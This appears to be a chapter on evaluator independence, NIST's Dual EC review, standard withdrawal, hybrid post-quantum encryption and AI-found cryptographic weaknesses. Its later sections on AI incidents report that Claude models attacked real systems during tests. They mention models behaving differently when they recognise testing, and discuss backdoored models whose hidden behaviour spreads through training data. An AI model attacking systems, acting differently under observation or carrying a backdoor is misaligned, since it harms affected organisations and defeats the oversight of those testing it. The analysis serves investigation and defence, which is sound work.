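### What a buyer can ask about an evaluator

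A buyer should first check that the evaluator looked for the right problem. The NSA's benchmark, for example, can't tell a bank whether its loan model has a trigger. The buyer can then ask about independence. The table gives answers for NIST, the NSA and the imagined evaluator whose evidence the developer redacted:

| Question | NIST on Dual EC | The NSA under the 2026 order | Private evaluator (imagined case) |
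|---|---|---|---|
| Could it judge the evidence without help from an interested party? | No | Probably | Yes, but only with the developer's data |
| Could it gain by keeping a weakness secret? | No | Yes | No obvious gain |
| Who controlled what the public could see? | NIST, except for the origin of the constants | The government | The developer, for the redacted evidence |
| Had it publicly criticised the party it depended on? | Not before 2013 | No public results | The buyer can check its past reports |
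| Who could overrule it? | Formally the Commerce Department, in practice the NSA | The White House | Nobody, if its contract protects its conclusions |

None of these evaluators does well on every question. NIST had no motive to hide a flaw but couldn't judge the advice it received. The NSA has the skill to judge a design but may have a motive to hide a flaw. A buyer is therefore better off with two evaluators who depend on different people than with two who depend on the same people. For a government agency and a company-funded laboratory to both clear a flawed model, each would have to fail for a different reason.

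Some of the answers should go into the contract. A buyer can require the developer to hand over every outside evaluation of the model from the past year, including unfavourable ones, which removes most of the benefit of hiring three evaluators and showing one report. The evaluator can agree to state what it asked to see but didn't get, who requested each redaction, and whether anyone changed its conclusions. A buyer can also ask when the evaluator last rejected a product. If it approved the last 50, they may all have been good, but the buyer has no evidence that the evaluator would ever reject one.

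Buyers could also choose and pay for the evaluator themselves, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A thorough evaluation might cost $2 million, which is too much for most city governments, but 40 of them could split it for $50,000 each. They would still need the developer to provide access, and 40 customers together are in a much better position to insist on it than one.

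## Reviews, withdrawal and replacement after a failure

Two independent evaluators can both miss a flaw, so a selection body also needs a way to find out what went wrong and to replace a product it has already approved. NIST had to do both after the Snowden reports of September 2013.

### Seven experts, seven reports

NIST began a review of its standards process in November 2013. In February 2014 its director asked NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to bring in technical experts, and the board recruited seven. Each expert wrote a separate report because federal law on advisory committees did not let them write a joint one, according to minutes that NIST published. The board drew on their work for its own report, and NIST released all eight documents.

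This legal accident was useful, because it exposed disagreements that a joint report would probably have smoothed over. The experts differed most on whether anyone had sabotaged Dual EC:

| Expert | Position in 2014 | View on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Rivest | Cryptographer, MIT | The standard almost certainly contains an NSA backdoor |
| Edward Felten | Computer scientist, Princeton | An NSA trapdoor is highly likely, but NIST acted in good faith |
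| Bart Preneel | Cryptographer, KU Leuven | NIST was negligent, and there is too little information to tell whether it was complicit |
| Ellen Richey | Chief risk officer, Visa | NIST's account is plausible, but other explanations remain possible |
| Vinton Cerf | Vice president, Google | A backdoor was possible |
| Steven Lipner | Security manager, Microsoft | No clear signs of a deliberate attempt by NIST or the NSA |
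| Fran Schrotter | Chief operating officer, ANSI | No view given |

Schrotter's employer accredits the banking-standards committee that approved Dual EC, so not all seven were complete outsiders.

The experts had two conference calls, a one-day meeting and a book of short summaries covering 24 NIST documents. NIST told them it had reviewed the technical questions and its own process but had not carried out a formal investigation. NIST asked the NSA about attending the meeting, but nobody from the agency came. The agency under suspicion also controlled part of the evidence, because the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could read it.

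The reviewers disagreed about what they had seen. Cerf wrote on 6 June that the group had completely open access to documents, including those NIST was collecting for freedom-of-information requests. Felten wrote on the same day that some relevant documents were still under legal review. Three weeks later, Richey wrote that the group had reviewed no original documents apart from legal ones. NIST released five large files of emails and meeting notes on 10 June, according to a NIST page (2016), and five of the seven reports are dated before then. NIST released more material in November, four months after the board had finished.

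Preneel said a proper reconstruction would need original records covering 17 years and three standards bodies. Even those records might be inconclusive, because any pressure on NIST's staff could have left no written trace. No formal investigation has established what anyone intended.

The experts agreed more about how NIST had gone wrong. Felten wrote that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time and deferred to the NSA. He also observed that committees that work by compromise, as the banking committee did, often accept a proposal that seems harmless if one determined member wants it. Some companies then built products from the committee's draft, which became an argument against changing it. Lipner found that NIST had handled objections so informally that it later struggled to document its decisions. Preneel added that NIST was publishing more standards than outside researchers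 had time to read.

### What NIST changed

NIST answered the recommendations in February 2015:

| Recommendation | NIST's response |
|---|---|
| Publish comments and analyses | Publish all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, and available analyses, unless the law prevents it |
| Hire more cryptographers | Spend an extra $6 million on cryptographic work inside and outside NIST |
| Let people appeal | Hear appeals about whether NIST followed its process, but not about a standard's content |
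| Change the relationship with the NSA | Review the 2010 memorandum and write a new version |
| Replace the elliptic curves | Ask for comments and hold a workshop in June 2015 |
| Review standards regularly | Adopt a seven-step life cycle and propose withdrawing six old standards |

Rivest had suggested at least two cryptographers for each standard, or about 40 in all. If a cryptographer costs $250,000 a year, $6 million would pay for 24, but NIST planned to spend some of the money on outside research.

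The appeals route would have been little help against Dual EC, because someone who objected that the algorithm could hide a trapdoor would have had to show that NIST had broken its own procedures. The experts disagreed about how far appeals should go. Lipner wanted NIST to take disputes with the NSA to the White House. Richey advised against appeals to higher levels of government unless the people deciding them cared only about technical merit and impartiality, which is hard to expect of officials who also oversee intelligence agencies.

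Rivest proposed that NIST ask the NSA whether any other standard would be unacceptable "if everyone knew what the NSA knows". If the agency refused to answer, NIST would treat every standard with significant NSA input as tainted and schedule it for replacement, unless it had a proof of security. NIST's response does not take up the proposal. The experts reviewing Simon and Speck later asked the NSA a similar question and got no answer, but they could vote to reject the ciphers.

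The cryptographer Tanja Lange, who later co-wrote a history of Dual EC, had also criticised NIST's relationship with the NSA. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, she called it "a collaboration between two unequal partners" and compared Dual EC with the Digital Signature Standard of the 1990s. In both cases, the public did not know where the algorithm had come from. NIST promised a revised memorandum but gave no date.

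The experts gave conflicting advice about the curves too. Felten wanted NIST to generate new ones in public, while Rivest wanted users to choose their own. Preneel noted that sharing a curve helps mass surveillance even if the curve was generated honestly, because an attacker who has done the heavy computation needed to break one key on it can break further keys with little extra work. NIST replied that it knew of no attack on its curves. In 2023 it added Curve25519 and another newer curve to its recommendations and kept P-256.

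NIST finished its new rules, NIST IR 7977, in March 2016. According to C4ISRNET, they rest on nine principles, including transparency, integrity, usability and "global acceptability", which NIST added after public comments. NIST promised to review and update the document at least every five years. In May 2026 the document's page, NIST (2016), still listed only the first version, although two updates were due by then. NIST may have reviewed the rules and found nothing to change.

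### Withdrawing a standard

Some standards weaken on a roughly predictable schedule. Preneel pointed out that NIST stopped accepting 80-bit security in 2013. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, an attacker gains one bit in that time. The 24 bits between 56 and 80 correspond to 36 years, so the 56-bit key in DES was adequate only until about 1977, the year DES became a standard. NIST withdrew its support for DES in 2004.

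An unexpected attack gives less warning, and users still need time to switch. NIST usually discourages an algorithm first and later forbids it for new data, while still allowing people to read old files or check old signatures. SHA-1 shows how long this can take. Researchers announced a serious attack in 2005, and others produced two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop buying modules that still use SHA-1.

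Dual EC was unusually easy to replace because the same standard already contained three other generators and each owner could switch alone. Two computers can exchange messages even if they generate random numbers differently. NIST still took 21 months from its first warning to publish the final revised document, partly because of unresolved questions about testing products. A method for agreeing on keys is harder to change because both computers have to support the new one.

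Old methods also remain in place when nobody has to act. In 2015, NIST proposed withdrawing six standards, including the one for Skipjack's key-recovery system, more than 20 years after a researcher had found its security failure. Rivest proposed that standards should expire unless NIST renewed them by a set date. If a review was overdue, the standard would expire and inconvenienced users would complain, whereas under the usual rule nobody may notice the delay. However, a busy agency might renew every standard without reviewing it.

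### Backup standards and hybrids

Rivest compared a backup algorithm to a car's emergency brake and wanted alternatives based on different assumptions, so that one discovery would be unlikely to break both. NIST declined to name a backup when it chose AES, but it has chosen one for post-quantum encryption.

ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key, depends on lattice problems. In 2025, NIST selected HQC as a backup "based on a different math approach", the difficulty of decoding certain error-correcting codes. Biometric Update reported that NIST planned to release a draft standard in about a year, take public comments for 90 days and publish the final standard in 2027. For digital signatures, NIST already has one finished standard based on lattices and another based on hash functions.

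A backup helps only after someone discovers that the main algorithm is weak and users switch. A hybrid uses two algorithms at once. A browser and a website can combine ML-KEM with X25519, a method based on Curve25519, as follows:

1. They use X25519 to agree on a secret *a*.
2. They use ML-KEM to agree on a second secret, *b*.
3. Each calculates the key K = H(*a*, *b*, *m*), where H is a hash function and *m* is a record of the messages they exchanged.

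An attacker who breaks only X25519 learns *a* but still has to guess the 256-bit secret *b*. Similarly, breaking only ML-KEM leaves the attacker to guess *a*. The connection stays secret as long as either algorithm remains unbroken and H is sound. Including X25519 adds little data, because the browser's X25519 message is 32 bytes long, compared with 1,184 bytes for the middle version of ML-KEM.

Suppose each algorithm has a 5% chance of failing within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if there is a 1% chance that a single discovery breaks both, and each still has a 5% chance of failing overall, that chance rises to about 1.2%. The two algorithms should therefore rest on different mathematics, so that a single discovery is less likely to break both.

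A hybrid doesn't protect against a fault that both halves share. If the computer generates both secrets with Dual EC, anyone who knows *d* may be able to predict them. Once quantum computers can break X25519, the hybrid will be only as strong as ML-KEM.

### The December 2026 findings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

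Both companies had planned to spend several years replacing the older cryptography in their own systems. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, which is much earlier than the government's deadlines:

| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US agencies' most important systems, for agreeing on keys | 2030 |
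| The same systems, for digital signatures | 2031 |
| All remaining US agency systems | 2035 |

The companies have just under seven months from their announcement to the end of June. They can attempt this because NIST called for candidates in 2016 and finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024. A similar process started in December 2026 would have lasted until 2034. The companies also control much of their own software, while other organisations have to wait for suppliers and may have devices that cannot accept new algorithms. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

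Switching doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this risk. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch and *z* the years until an attack works. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will be exposed too early. If a hospital must keep medical records secret for ten years, needs four years to switch and faces a working attack in eight, the sum is 14. Cutting the switch to six months lowers the sum to 10.5, which still exceeds eight, but it would protect three and a half more years of new messages.

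### Should the companies publish the details?

The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates. They have restricted access to the findings and consulted the government about what to disclose. The case for delay is good, because publishing an attack before most users can switch would help criminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

But secrecy also harms defenders. A bank with hundreds of systems doesn't know which to repair first. In its guidance, the NSA lists methods to remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but doesn't say that anyone has broken them. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. Users can't tell how far this advice reflects the new findings. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so someone else may find the same weaknesses.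 Meanwhile, the NSA, which also collects intelligence, knows more about these weaknesses than the people who depend on the affected algorithms.

Anthropic had handled another discovery more openly. On 16 November it shared new results about lattices with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Two weeks later the group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had found a quantum attack on some lattice problems related to ML-KEM. These problems can be made larger by increasing either the size *n* of each block or the number *k* of blocks. The attack's advantage appears as *n* grows, but ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and uses a larger *k* in its stronger versions. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations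 against ML-KEM's smallest version.

CIRG recommends hybrids, systems that can change algorithms quickly, and more standards based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It also urges AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. The effort matters because a model's failure to find an attack is weak evidence that a system is secure if the model searched for only an hour.

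| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who is known to have seen the details early | CIRG members and the US government | The US government |
| What the public received | The mathematics and an outside assessment | A statement that weaknesses exist |
| Practical danger | None at present | No immediate threat, according to the companies |
| Can outsiders check this? | Yes | No |

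The greater danger justifies some of the extra secrecy. But the companies could publish a hash of their full findings now, so that nobody could quietly change them later, and set a date for releasing them. They could also show the findings to a few outside cryptographers who agree to keep them secret temporarily. The researchers who found the flaw in Infineon's RSA keys told the company privately about eight months before they published. A weakness in widely used mathematics may need longer, but a delay without an end date would leave the public relying on the word of the companies and the government.

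The episode also makes a backup more urgent. The NSA wants users to move quickly to standards that depend heavily on lattices, just after new results lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the kind of lattices those standards use. CIRG still advises against delaying the move, because existing systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. Organisations that switch early in 2027 may do so before HQC is ready. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Organisations also have to switch off the old algorithm, which some phone makers failed to do with GEA-1.

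### Who investigates an AI incident

In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic, which makes the models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates them, published reports. Neither was in the same position as the seven experts who reviewed NIST.

Anthropic was investigating its own product. A developer can examine a model's weights, internal signals and training records, so it has the best chance of finding a cause, but it also decides which of this evidence outsiders see. The Institute doesn't sell the models and has less reason to play down their faults. But it depends on developers for access, and it has worked with Anthropic on research, including the study that planted backdoors with 250 documents. Two such reports are better than one because each organisation can contradict the other, but the two organisations still need to keep working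 together.

An outside panel could examine both. It should include people who depend on neither organisation, and each member should be free to publish a separate opinion. One member might conclude that the model had ignored clear warnings, while another might blame the people who set up the test. Buyers would learn from that disagreement, just as readers in 2014 could see that Rivest and Lipner drew different conclusions from the same briefings. CIRG offers a quicker arrangement because its experts are already in contact before an incident, but its statement on lattices gives only the group's collective view and doesn't show who disagreed.

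AI investigators can rerun an incident, which NIST's reviewers could not do with the committee meetings of 2005. With the same model and test environment, they can run the scenario a thousand times and change one detail at a time. If the model attacks in 30% of runs with the original instructions and in 2% with clearer ones, the instructions were probably an important cause. The panel would need the exact version of the model, the full instructions and the logs, and a developer could make the reruns impossible by retiring the model soon after the incident. The model may also behave differently in the reruns if it recognises that it is being tested.

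Outsiders have a harder time checking what changed afterwards. A developer can say that it has retrained a model, and an evaluator can say that it has isolated its test network, without giving evidence of either. In its 2015 response, NIST answered the main recommendations one by one, which makes it a useful example. After an AI incident, a buyer could ask for a similar list, with dates, and for someone else to repeat the failed test on the new version.

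### Replacing a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every customer in a day, much faster than anyone can remove a cipher from millions of devices, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model. In both cases the buyer needs a replacement, because a contractual right to suspend the model immediately is of little use if doing so stops the buyer's work.

The buyer should prepare while nothing is wrong:

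1. List every system that uses the model, with the exact version, instructions and connected tools.
2. Keep test cases from real work, including past failures, somewhere the supplier doesn't control.
3. Set up a second supplier's model and run the same cases on it regularly. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another.
4. Keep the last working version and its settings, or confirm how long the supplier will keep them, and practise switching back.

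Rolling back to the previous version works well when an update causes an obvious fault. It is less useful against a suspected backdoor, because the supplier may have trained both versions on the same poisoned data. In that case the buyer needs a second supplier, and should check that the replacement product isn't built on the same underlying model.

A careful buyer would move work to the replacement gradually, but rare faults take time to appear. Suppose the replacement makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests and the buyer handles 50,000 requests a day. The buyer would have to send it about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That takes 60 days if the replacement gets 1% of the requests, and six days if it gets 10%. A buyer that distrusts the old model too much to wait may have to accept the less tested one, or have people make its most sensitive decisions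 for a while.

Replacement also leaves the old model's work in place. Debian users had to replace the weak keys they had made, even after repairing the generator. A bank may have to recheck loans that a suspect model approved, and a software company may have to inspect code that such a model wrote. Neither can do this without records of which model produced what. If the buyer trained another model on the old model's answers, the buyer has to examine the newly trained model too. Reading the answers may not be enough, because a hidden behaviour can spread through training data that looks harmless.

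### Why two models are not a hybrid

A buyer might hope to avoid an emergency replacement by running two suppliers' models side by side. In a hybrid, a fixed formula combines two secrets, and one sound algorithm is enough to keep the result secret. There is no such formula for two models' answers. Suppose a bank uses two models to judge loans, and one has a backdoor:

| Bank's rule | Backdoor that approves bad loans | Backdoor that refuses good loans |
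|---|---|---|
| Approve only if both models approve | Fails if the sound model refuses | Succeeds |
| Approve if either model approves | Succeeds | Fails if the sound model approves |
| Send disagreements to a person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |

Even the favourable cases depend on the sound model being right. If it wrongly approves 5% of bad applications, a fraudster who controls the other model can submit 60 varied applications and have about a 95% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. Sixty guesses at a 256-bit secret would have almost no chance of success. Models from different suppliers also tend to make the same mistakes, which can make the second model a weaker check than its accuracy suggests.

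Combining answers is even harder when they are reports or computer programs. Someone has to choose between two drafts or merge them, and may pick the one with the hidden flaw.

The second model can add new risks. Each algorithm in a hybrid handles only its own secret, so breaking one does not reveal the other's. But two models that do the same job both read the customer's data. If either can send emails or change files, it can do harm before anyone compares their answers.

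The arrangement works best when one kind of mistake is easy to correct. The bank could require both models to approve a loan and send every refusal to a loan officer. It could also block both models from accessing the payment system until the decision is final.
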